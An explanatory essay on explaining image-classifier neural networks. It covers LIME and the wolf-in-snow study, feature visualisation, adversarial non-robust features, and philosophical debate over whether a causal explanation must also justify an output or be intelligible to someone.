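# Explaining neural networks: causal answers and human-intelligible justifications

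## The two families of methods and the two kinds of question

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "wolf", through a long series of small calculations. The network learns the rule that connects the two from examples, without anyone writing it. People who build or use networks often want to know why a network produced a particular output. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) traces research on that question back to the late 1980s. The field is now called explainable artificial intelligence, and its researchers still disagree about what would count as an answer.

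### A chain of known calculations

The basic part of a network is the unit. A unit takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, for instance replacing any negative total with zero. The single number that comes out is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers. Those in the first layer work on the colour values of the image's pixels, those in the next layer work on the activations of the first, and so on up to a last layer, which yields one number for each possible label. An image classifier outputs the label with the highest number. "Deep" networks have anywhere from five to hundreds of layers between input and output, according to Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*

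Training sets the weights, which usually start as random numbers. A program runs labelled photographs through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, and no one enters any rules about ears or muzzles. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, holds 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand.

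In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a small classifier of this kind, which labels photographs as wolves or huskies. They took the first layers of Inception, a network that Google had already trained on photographs, and added one unit that performs logistic regression: it computes a weighted sum of the activations in an early layer and converts it into a probability of "wolf". They trained only this unit's weights on photographs of wolves and huskies.

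Anyone with a copy of such a classifier could print out every multiplication and addition that led from a given photograph to "wolf". The printout would be complete and correct, but useless to nearly everyone. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that people already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about deep networks, but that these facts give them no grasp of the principles behind the networks' behaviour. By contrast, a small decision tree is a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, so a reader can explain its output by following the branch that applied. Ras and colleagues observe that following the steps of a deep network's inference does not yield an explanation, because there may be millions of weights and their joint effect is hard to analyse. Such a system is usually called a "black box", which is slightly misleading because every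 part of it can be inspected, but people still lack a way to say in ordinary terms why the output was "wolf".

### Feature visualisation and attribution

Feature visualisation is used to investigate what one part of a network at a time, usually a single unit, responds to. Researchers look for images that activate the unit as strongly as possible, either by searching an existing collection or by generating them through activation maximisation. In activation maximisation, a program starts from random noise, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit for which this procedure produced several different kinds of ball.

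They also give a reason for making images instead of collecting them. Suppose the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show wolves standing in snow. We can't tell from these photographs whether the unit responds to the wolf or the snow, because the two always appear together. An image built up from noise should contain only what raises the activation, so they argue that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them.

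Attribution methods score each part of a particular input for its contribution to a particular output. Laid over the photograph, the scores make an attribution map. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a well-known attribution method, LIME, which uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of "wolf". Then it fits a simple formula, with one weight per patch, that predicts those probabilities from which patches were present, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. Other attribution methods calculate their scores from the network's internals.

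So a feature visualisation describes a unit across all the inputs it might ever receive, while an attribution map describes a single case.

### Why the same methods turn up in neuroscience

The question that feature visualisation addresses is older than artificial networks of this size. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat and recorded which ones made a neuron in its brain fire. Much later work of this sort concerns the ventral stream, the chain of areas in the primate brain that recognises objects. It runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Neurons in V1 respond to simple things, such as an edge at a certain angle in a certain place, while many neurons in IT respond to whole objects or faces. Image classifiers progress in a roughly similar way from early layers to late ones.

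The resemblance goes beyond layout. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, reports that researchers regard deep networks as the best artificial model of how primates judge visual similarity, partly because of electrical recordings from the ventral stream. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, add that networks are attractive in practice because they capture neural responses unusually well and give the experimenter access to every part, which nobody has with a brain. They note that both families of methods can be used in both fields. Experimenters have already used activation maximisation on neurons in living monkeys.

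Researchers disagree about how much the resemblance between networks and brains proves. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) accepts that networks reproduce many features of the brain's representations, but treats it as an open question whether that progress helps to explain cognition. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that there is remarkably weak evidence that networks recognise objects the way people do. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses their paper.

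### The wolf, the husky and the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained their wolf classifier badly, hand-picking 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

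The LIME experiment tested whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels, eight of which were correct. The classifier had labeled one wolf without snow "husky" and one husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

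Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three independent readers. The 12 who did so beforehand had also suggested other patterns, and students were much more certain about the snow after seeing the explanations.

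The effect is large for so small a group, and Ribeiro and colleagues mention the sample size. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, so some of the 13 extra students may have spotted the snow simply because they had a second look and a second prompt to think about it.

Later work has been less encouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious cue, a feature that appears alongside a label in the training photographs but has no real connection to it. When participants were not warned about the cue, none of the three kinds of explanation tested led them to conclusively reject the faulty classifiers. The user study did not test LIME, so it does not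 overturn the 2016 result, but it suggests that the snow was an easy case.

The classifier was a toy even in 2016, but the fault it illustrates is common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still uses the wolf in the snow as a standard example, alongside a classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss such faults because the test photographs often contain the same cue as the training photographs. If Ribeiro and colleagues had tested their classifier only on wolves in snow and huskies on grass, it would have looked almost perfect.

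### Cause, justification and intelligibility

Take the husky on snow that came out as "wolf". Someone who asks why may be asking for any of several things.

They may want to know which factors made the classifier output "wolf" and not "husky". This is a causal why-question, and the answer is the snow.

Someone may want to know whether "wolf" was a correct or acceptable output. The answer is a justification, a reason in favour of the output, whether or not that reason helped produce it. Snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf, even when the animal is a wolf and the snow led the classifier to label it correctly. A zoologist could justify the label by pointing to the animal's long legs and narrow chest, which are good reasons even though they played no part in the classifier's calculation.

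People who ask for an explanation may also need one that they, in particular, can follow. An explanation is intelligible to a stated audience if that audience can grasp it and use it, for example to predict what the system will do next. Experimenters can test this directly. In a study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants saw a handful of a classifier's decisions with explanations, then had to predict its output on seven new images. A student who has learned that the wolf classifier relies on snow would do well on a similar test of that classifier. A full printout of its weights and activations contains the same cause but would not help any student. Ribeiro and colleagues say that intelligibility depends on the audience. Specialists may be able to read a small statistical network, while lay people may prefer a short list of weighted factors. They recruited students who had taken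 machine-learning courses because the task required some familiarity with spurious cues, so their result does not show how other people would have interpreted the maps.

The causal answer in this case is very easy to understand, but it is not a justification. The students were put off because they understood it. Ras and colleagues allow for this when they say that someone can understand how a network reached an outcome without accepting the outcome as justified.

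### Intervention, faithfulness and plausibility

To check that the snow was the cause, we change the snow and leave everything else alone. This is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one factor, in the input or inside the system, to see what else changes. Greying out the snowy patches, as LIME does, is an intervention on the input. Geiger and colleagues give a definition that also covers the inside of the model. In their definition, an intervention holds some of the model's quantities at chosen values, instead of the values the model would have computed, and lets everything else run as before.

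One could run the wolf classifier on a photograph of a husky on grass, save the activations of some group of units, and paste those values in while the classifier processes the husky on snow. If the output flips from "wolf" to "husky", the effect of the snow passes through those units. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same operation on a larger image classifier, where the test is whether the swap raises the "vacuum cleaner" score enough to change the prediction.

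Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that an explanation can have either property without the other. A map for the misclassified husky that highlighted the muzzle and ears would look sensible but be unfaithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a common measure of plausibility, which is how closely the highlighted parts match those that human annotators picked out. The faithful map, which highlights the snow, would score badly on this measure because annotators asked to mark the evidence for "wolf" would mark the animal. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about persuasive but wrong explanations, and they give the example of a judge who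 relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Even in this example, an explanation can be more or less faithful. "Snow" approximates what the classifier responded to, but the behaviour on the 60 extra photographs suggests that "a pale area low in the picture" would be closer. The difference would matter for a husky on a white beach. Researchers can at least check an explanation of the wolf classifier against the fault its makers planted. For most networks they have no known answer to check against, so they use indirect measures that can disagree with one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

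### Three positions

Buckner holds that causal explanation and justification are separate tasks. On his view, feature visualisation and attribution may explain why a network or a monkey's neuron responded as it did without giving us anything we would accept as a reason.

A rival position is that a causal account explains nothing until some stated audience can understand and use it. Ribeiro and colleagues take a similar position when they make intelligibility an essential criterion.

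The other rival view is that a causal answer requires interventions on the parts inside the system, and that a picture without such interventions is at best a hypothesis. This view draws on work by Geiger and colleagues and on *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which Buckner himself wrote with Raphaël Millière.

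## The view that causal explanation and justification are separate tasks

Buckner's argument is part of a defence of deep networks against four common complaints, one of which is that nobody can interpret what goes on inside a network. He replies that this counts against networks only if some obvious alternative does better, and critics usually have an adult human in mind. He tries to show that the critics are comparing networks with an idealised picture of human thought, not that networks are easy to interpret.

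### Two kinds of question about a decision

Buckner distinguishes questions of explanatory rationality from questions of justificatory rationality. The first are about what led an agent to its decision, meaning the evidence or grounds on which it acted. The second are about whether the decision was correct or trustworthy, and a good answer to them need not mention what caused the decision.

In an earlier draft of the article, Buckner defined explanatory rationality more plainly, as a matter of which factors caused the agent to produce this output and not some other. This is the causal why-question, and it suits an image classifier better. It is more natural to say that snow caused the output "wolf" than that snow was the ground on which the classifier acted, because the second description implies that a classifier has grounds for what it does. Buckner's argument about feature visualisation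 does not depend on the stronger wording.

He illustrates the distinction with questions from an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. He says explanatory rationality covers why the model produced its output and not another, and how a user can fix a mistake. Justificatory rationality, in his view, covers when the model succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and especially "Why was that the correct thing to do?"

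*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which Gunning (2017) presented for DARPA, lists six questions but leaves out that last one, even though it is the only one that plainly calls for a justification. The others on that side are about reliability. A hospital could find out when a classifier succeeds and fails by running it on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, without anyone giving a reason for any output.

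Causal answers also help with questions about trust. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, fewer students trusted the wolf classifier after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The two kinds of question are different, but the answer to one is often relevant to the other. This is compatible with Buckner's claim that we should not expect a single approach to answer both kinds at once.

### Anthropofabulation

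Buckner blames the habit of treating causal explanation and justification as one task on a bias he named "anthropofabulation" in 2013. People with this bias assume that a mental ability must take the particular form it takes in humans. For example, Buckner says, they might suppose that only animals that navigate by sight can have a mental map, when a bat might build one from echoes. They also overestimate how well humans perform, because introspection and cultural tradition lead us to believe that we reason dispassionately and know our own motives.

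The bias has spoiled experiments. Researchers compared children sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers behind Plexiglas. According to Buckner, they overlooked the difference in conditions because they assumed that human performance could not depend on such support.

Buckner thinks psychology has refuted the inflated idea that people who give reasons for an action are directly reporting what caused it, since people readily invent plausible reasons for things they did because of something else, or did not do at all. If the idea were true, one answer would give both the cause and the justification, and it would seem fair to demand the same of a network.

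Showing that a view comes from bias does not show that it is wrong. A patient or a defendant may want a single account that gives both the true cause of a decision and a good reason for it, even if people don't usually provide one. Buckner grants that there may be good grounds for demanding more of networks than of people, and argues only about whether the comparison between them is fair.

### Pig-snails and monkey neurons

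Some of the best-known pictures in this field come from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They ran an image classifier on a photograph of clouds and repeatedly altered it to strengthen whatever the network had detected. Animals appeared in the sky, captioned "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird", "Admiral Dog" and "Dog-Fish". According to Buckner, strange images like these are one reason people think networks are opaque. If a network detects pig-snails, it is detecting something that a person would not recognise.

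Buckner answers that activation maximisation is nothing like introspection. Nobody can introspect and produce the image that would most excite one neuron in their own visual cortex, so there is no human result to compare with the pig-snail. A fair comparison would apply the same method to a brain. Ponce and colleagues did so with neurons in living monkeys, and Buckner judges the resulting images "similarly chimerical". He concludes that such methods may help explain what caused the network or the monkey to react as it did, but that we should not expect the images to work as justifications. An image's strangeness is therefore not evidence that it misrepresents what drives a unit.

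Unlike the draft, the published article notes that the visual cortex probably spreads its representations over many neurons, so a single neuron may have no function that a person could name. This makes strange images less surprising, but if one neuron's activity means little by itself, a picture of what excites it explains only a small part of why the monkey reacted.

The pig-snail is also a poor example of activation maximisation. Buckner describes that method as finding what one unit responds to. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead picked a whole layer and fed each altered picture back in, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird came to look more and more like one. They had trained the network mostly on animals, and they called the results a "remix" of features it had learned. The pig-snail therefore reflects many units, the shapes of those clouds and the repeated amplification,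 and the network need not contain anything that detects pig-snails.

A less famous picture in the same post supports Buckner's view better, because it shows that an image people easily understand can still fail as a justification. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for the label "dumbbell", every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Like the snow behind the wolves, the arm may well be part of the cause, but it is no reason to call something a dumbbell.

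The argument has another gap. Buckner writes of explaining the reaction to a particular picture, but activation maximisation shows what would activate a unit most strongly, regardless of which picture the network is given. To explain why a classifier labelled a husky in a particular photograph "wolf", someone would also have to show that the feature was present in that photograph and that the unit's activation affected the output.

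### Causes that people cannot see

Work on adversarial examples provides much better evidence that true causes can be unintuitive. These are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a network mislabel them. In the standard example, a network labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after a change too faint for people to notice.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint changes behind such errors act on real patterns in photographs, which help predict the correct label even though people do not see them. Many researchers had instead treated the errors as glitches.

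The definitions cover a choice between two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. It is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over all images. This means f tends to be high for one class and low for the other. A feature is robust if it stays useful when an opponent makes the most damaging permitted small change δ to each image, so that the average of the lowest values of y·f(x + δ) is still above zero. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it doesn't favour ears or tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

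To test whether such patterns are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training photograph, they chose a target label, altered the photograph slightly until the classifier output that label, and relabelled the photograph to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" while still looking exactly like a dog. They then trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

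In one version they chose the target labels at random, so what a person could see in a picture had almost no connection with its label. In the other they gave every class the next class's label, so all the dogs might be labeled "frog". A classifier that learned from the visible content of those pictures would label real dogs "frog" and fail the test.

The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

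| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine animal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with every class moved to the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most striking result, because the visible content counted against the right answer. It is also safer than the result for the random version, where Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy could have come from ordinary visible features that the alterations had slightly strengthened. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with alterations computed from a classifier they had trained to resist tampering, which therefore made little use of brittle patterns. Accuracy dropped to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones.

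They conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They also criticise methods that steer explanations towards what people find natural, such as Olah and colleagues' feature visualisation, because these methods hide features that the network uses. Mordvintsev and colleagues needed this kind of steering to produce good images for "banana". They required neighbouring pixels to resemble each other, as they do in photographs. A visualisation may therefore look sensible partly because of such constraints.

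Later work supports the main result but not all the related claims. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the experiment with seemingly mislabelled pictures and again reports good accuracy on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues had also claimed that filtering brittle features out of the training photographs would produce a classifier that resists tampering. But in the newer results, classifiers trained on filtered photographs got only 2.0% of tampered pictures right, against 61.6% for classifiers trained directly to resist tampering. Some adversarial examples also use no predictive feature at all. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some in 2019, and the 2026 paper calls them "adversarial bugs".

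Buckner's argument requires only that a network can classify photographs correctly from patterns that mean nothing to people, and that part of the finding held up. The experiment does not show how much an ordinary classifier relies on these patterns, or whether they determined any particular output.

These patterns fail as justifications in a different way from the snow. Snow is easy to understand but is bad evidence for a wolf, whereas a non-robust feature may be good evidence for the correct label even though nobody can see it. Buckner argues that if a feature predicts well, it is hard to call a network's use of it a mistake just because humans can't detect it. He suggests that such features may have helped the AlphaFold system to outdo human modellers at predicting how proteins fold. So when he says that a cause may not provide an "intelligible justification", he could mean that it doesn't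 justify the label, or only that humans can't understand how it does.

### How much people can guess

But people can sometimes work out how a network labeled an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures that look like abstract patterns or television static but that a network labels with high confidence as familiar objects, and ordinary pictures that had been visibly altered. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw 48 of the abstract patterns, each with two possible labels, and guessed which label the network had given. They were right 74% of the time, where chance was 50%.

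Buckner takes this as a sign that networks capture something of how people judge what things look like. A person can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. The networks in these studies had to pick a label from a fixed list, so they had no way to indicate whether an image looked like something or actually showed it.

The agreement between participants and the network is weaker than it first appeared. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the experiments in which participants chose from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance, but a participant needed only two matches out of 48 to be counted. On average, participants matched the network on about 10% of the images, where chance was 2%. None of the 335 participants matched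 it on half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the images and offered wrong labels that suited the picture. For example, one image contained a fluorescent orange curve and the network had labelled it "volcano". Participants chose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Across the ten images, participants agreed with the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, although the network's confidence in its labels was over 99%. When the wrong labels were random, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out some labels and then guessed among the rest.

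None of this tests the kind of alteration that Ilyas and colleagues used. Zhou and Firestone chose visible patterns and doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They thought eyesight might be the obstacle, since the changes are sometimes too small for a monitor to display. If they are right, magnifying the pattern would let people see it, but people might still be unable to interpret it.

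### Explaining without being understood

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that a network's output has an explanation even when it depends on a pattern that nobody can follow. They apply each of four standard accounts of scientific explanation to a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms and agreed with expert radiologists on 77% of test images.

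On the deductive-nomological account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. For the mammogram network, the deduction would start from every weight and connection, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the output is the most probable class. On the inductive-statistical account, an explanation cites statistical laws and facts that make the event probable. The training procedure and the 41,479 training images would then explain why the network is usually right. On the causal-mechanical account, an explanation traces the processes and interactions that led to the event, which for the network are the signals passing from layer to layer. The new mechanists describe the parts of a system and what each part does, which for a network means its units and layers and the signals they send.

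Erasmus and colleagues then argue that complexity cannot stop an explanation of any of these kinds from being one. If an output x follows from a law L and some facts E, it still follows when we replace L with a hundred smaller laws that together entail it, though the deduction is much harder to understand. Likewise, a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Complexity reduces understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. They use "interpretation" only for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and they count LIME as a method of doing that.

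Carl Craver, whose work with David Kaplan also separates explaining from being understood, goes further. Erasmus and colleagues attribute to him the view that explanations are the physical things and processes themselves, not descriptions of them, so it makes no sense to call one good or bad. They agree that an explanation need not satisfy anyone, but they find this version unhelpful here. It would make every network explainable simply because it exists, and people who call for explainable AI want something that a person can give them.

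These accounts support Buckner's claim that a causal explanation does not have to make intuitive sense, but they give less support to his hopes for feature visualisation and attribution. By the standard of Erasmus and colleagues, the full printout of the wolf classifier's calculations is already an explanation, with or without these methods. They accept that irrelevant premises make a deductive explanation worse, but still count it as an explanation. But someone who asks why the classifier labelled the husky "wolf" and not "husky" wants the irrelevant parts removed. The printout lists the numbers for the ears along with those for the snow, and does not show that the classifier would have labelled the same dog "husky" on grass.

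The philosopher Andrés Páez rejects the whole approach and holds that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible.

### Premises that need evidence

The distinction between a cause and a justification needs no experimental support, but Buckner's conclusions about the methods do, because they depend on the assumption that feature visualisation and attribution find causes. The strangeness of an image is not evidence for or against the method having found causes, since a procedure that found none could also produce chimeras. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can use patterns that people do not see. They did not show that either family of methods reveals those patterns, and they gave a reason to think that some of the methods hide them.

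The comparison with monkeys assumes that brains and networks behave alike under these methods. Both sets of pictures look odd, but this is weak evidence for the assumption, because they might look odd for unrelated reasons, including the way researchers generated them.

Buckner also assumes that the reasons people give for their own decisions are no better as reports of causes than the explanations given for networks' decisions. People sometimes invent reasons, but to show that humans and networks are on a par, researchers would need to know how often people do this in ordinary decisions, when no experimenter is trying to mislead them.

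## The view that an explanation must be understood by someone

Erasmus and colleagues would count a full printout of the wolf classifier's calculations as an explanation, even though hardly anyone could use it. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that their position is either trivial or false. He considers it trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes that produced an output, whether or not anyone can describe them, because every output has causes. He considers it false if an explanation is a true description that someone could write down, because he denies that opaque networks always allow one. He would rather stop talking about explanation in AI and ask whether people understand the systems they use.

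### Whether the four accounts fit a network

The deductive-nomological account requires every statement in an explanation to be true, both the laws and the particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues replace the laws with a list of the network's weights. Páez objects that nobody could check whether the list is true, because we have no direct access to a network's hidden layers.

This is a mistake, because "hidden" layers are just those between the input and the output, and anyone who has the program can read their weights. The neuroscientist Jessica Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, notes that all of a network's parameters and activities are accessible. Páez relies on the fact that many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well. Nobody could work out a classifier's weights from the training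 photographs alone, but anyone who has the classifier can look them up. The objection does apply to outsiders, such as a defendant scored by a company's secret program, though a secret three-line formula would be just as hard for the defendant to check.

Páez also doubts that the laws would be deterministic, since a second run might give a different decision. Later in the same chapter he says that a trained model does not behave randomly, which is true of an ordinary image classifier. Training involves chance, and LIME's maps can vary from run to run because it greys out patches at random, but the wolf classifier gives the same photograph the same label each time.

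His complaint that nobody can relate the weights to features of the photograph is fair, because the effect of one input depends on all the others. But Erasmus and colleagues already grant that complexity makes explanations harder to understand, so the complaint is an objection to their view only if we already accept that an explanation must be understood.

Páez has a stronger case about laws. Carl Hempel, who developed the account, required laws to be general and ruled out summaries of particular facts. The weights of the wolf classifier are particular facts about one program. Erasmus and colleagues could count the weights as facts instead and use the rules of arithmetic as the laws, but the result would be a calculation that contains no law of nature.

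The inductive-statistical account fits even less well. Hempel meant it to show why a single event should be expected, whereas Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a network's accuracy rate. Páez points out that a high accuracy rate does not explain how a network reached any particular output. If we already know that a cat classifier is reliable, hearing that it will probably label a cat "cat" tells us nothing new.

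Páez argues against the two causal accounts that the signals in a network are numbers, which do not transfer energy or collide as physical things do. He says the computer's circuits contain real causal processes, but that nobody could match them to the calculations. This claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that programmers routinely read a unit's activation out of a computer's memory. His objection also does not apply to the interventionist account of the philosopher James Woodward. As Thompson describes that account, explaining something means showing what it depends on and how it would change under other conditions. Replacing the snow with grass changes the wolf classifier's output, even if numbers don't transfer energy. Páez himself says that an account of this kind would have suited networks better.

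He has therefore shown that some of the four accounts fit networks badly, but not that there is no true explanation to be had.

### Understanding as an ability

Páez's case for making understanding the aim does not depend on that argument. He borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who answers "carbon dioxide" when asked what causes global warming has named the cause, but doesn't understand the warming without some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Páez adopts the view that understanding is an ability, above all the ability to say what would happen if things were different. Experimenters can test for this ability, which differs from the feeling of understanding. Thompson quotes Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

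In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez observes that science students are supposed to become experts eventually, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a program to learn as much about it as a computer scientist. Researchers often forget this and build explanations that suit themselves.

Páez favours surrogate models, which are simple stand-ins for a network, such as a short list of if-then rules that gives roughly the same outputs. A surrogate is always partly wrong because, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out, a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. Páez thinks a surrogate only has to be true enough for its user's purposes.

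One of his examples, a list of rules for predicting strokes, does not really support him. The rules did about as well as a more complex type of program trained on the same data, but their makers did not derive them from a network. A doctor who masters them understands the rules, and perhaps something about strokes, but has learned nothing about how any black box works.

The experiments that Páez cites have mixed results as well. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) gave some people counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a system to give other advice. These people did no better than people given no explanation at naming the factor that decided the advice or predicting the advice in new situations. Rules helped people name the factor but not predict new advice. Prediction is close to what Páez means by understanding, so this result is disappointing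 for rules too. However, a 2009 study found that rules gave people better understanding than counterfactuals.

Páez says that attribution maps show people what caused an output but not why. This seems too harsh for the wolf classifier, since anyone who has learned that it relies on snow can predict new outputs, as his own test requires. LIME's maps help there because people can easily infer a general rule from a few of them. If the highlighted patches had followed no pattern that people could put into words, seeing ten maps would have helped little more than seeing one.

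Thompson argues that human abilities should not decide what counts as an explanation. A true explanation sent by aliens would still be true, she argues, even if no human could understand it. Standards of intelligibility also change. Páez himself repeats de Regt's example of gravity. Seventeenth-century physicists generally thought that only pushes and collisions made sense as causes, but in the eighteenth century physicists treated Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, as the model of an intelligible force. Scientists who had insisted on the earlier standard would have rejected the better theory. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) adds that philosophers developed this notion of intelligibility mainly for physics. It is unclear how far it applies to neuroscience, which has many models but no fundamental theory.

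This is a good reason not to say that a causal account explains nothing until someone understands it. It is a weaker objection to Páez, who has given up the word "explanation" and asks what people need. Thompson agrees that an explanation has no impact unless at least some people can eventually understand it. She treats intelligibility as one consideration in the search for true explanations.

### A short formula for V1

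In the two *Explanatory models in neuroscience* papers, Cao and Yamins (2021) say that a model explains a natural system, such as the visual system, if it both describes causal relationships in that system and is "cognitively manipulable". A model is cognitively manipulable if people can work out, in their heads or with suitable tools, how changing one thing would affect another.

Their example of a model that people can manipulate is a formula for neurons in V1. It describes the pattern of light and dark that a neuron responds to best, known as a Gabor filter:

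g(x, y) ∝ exp[−(x² + y²)/2] · exp[2πi f (x cos θ + y sin θ)]

Here x and y give a position in the image. The first factor is a round blob, strongest in the middle and fading outwards. The second is a set of parallel stripes, where f sets how closely packed they are and θ sets their angle. Multiplying the two gives a small striped patch with soft edges. The model neuron multiplies this patch point by point with part of an image, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, as a unit in a network does.

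A neuroscientist can predict from this formula, without running anything, that a bar at the neuron's preferred angle will excite it strongly and that a bar at a slightly different angle will excite it less. They can also predict that removing every filter for one angle would make the model worse at detecting edges at that angle.

Nobody can picture what a deep network will output for a new photograph, and there may be no short formula for its trained weights. Cao and Yamins see no reason to expect one for the brain either, because repeated adjustment by evolution or training usually produces something complicated. Even for V1, the formula is only an approximation, and an early layer of a deep network predicts the neurons' responses much more accurately.

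### Why a system is built the way it is

Cao and Yamins suggest that we can still understand such a system through its task and the constraints it works under. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a one-layer network to pass on images accurately while keeping its total activity low. Patterns much like Gabor filters emerged, although Olshausen and Field had not built any in. This suggests that V1 has edge detectors because they represent natural images efficiently.

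Deep networks extend the idea to later visual areas. Engineers trained these networks to recognise objects without using brain recordings, yet the networks' layers predict neural responses in V1, V4 and IT. Cao and Yamins conclude that the neurons respond as they do because recognising objects requires it.

That conclusion follows only if there are few ways to do the task. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into a thousand classes. Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. By this definition a harder task can't have more solutions, so they expect any two systems that solve it, such as a brain and a network, to be more alike. They call this the contravariance principle. But a smaller set of solutions may still contain very different ones, and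 they accept that the principle is a heuristic. Some features of the brain may also be accidents of evolutionary history, and then no task explains them.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) have since proved a version of the principle for pairs of artificial networks with similar layouts. Suppose we can compute the second network's values exactly from weighted sums of the first's in two neighbouring layers. Then at least a fraction m/d of the first network's units in the earlier layer each have a matching unit in the second network, where d is the number of units in that layer and m is the smallest number such a layer needs for the task. If the task needs all 1,000 units in a layer, they all have matches, but if it needs only 100, the theorem guarantees matches for only a tenth of them. The guarantee is therefore weak for networks with many spare units. Yamins and Nayebi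 also proved that for suitably small networks and hard tasks, a match in the last layer implies matches in earlier ones. The theorems do not establish that a brain meets their conditions.

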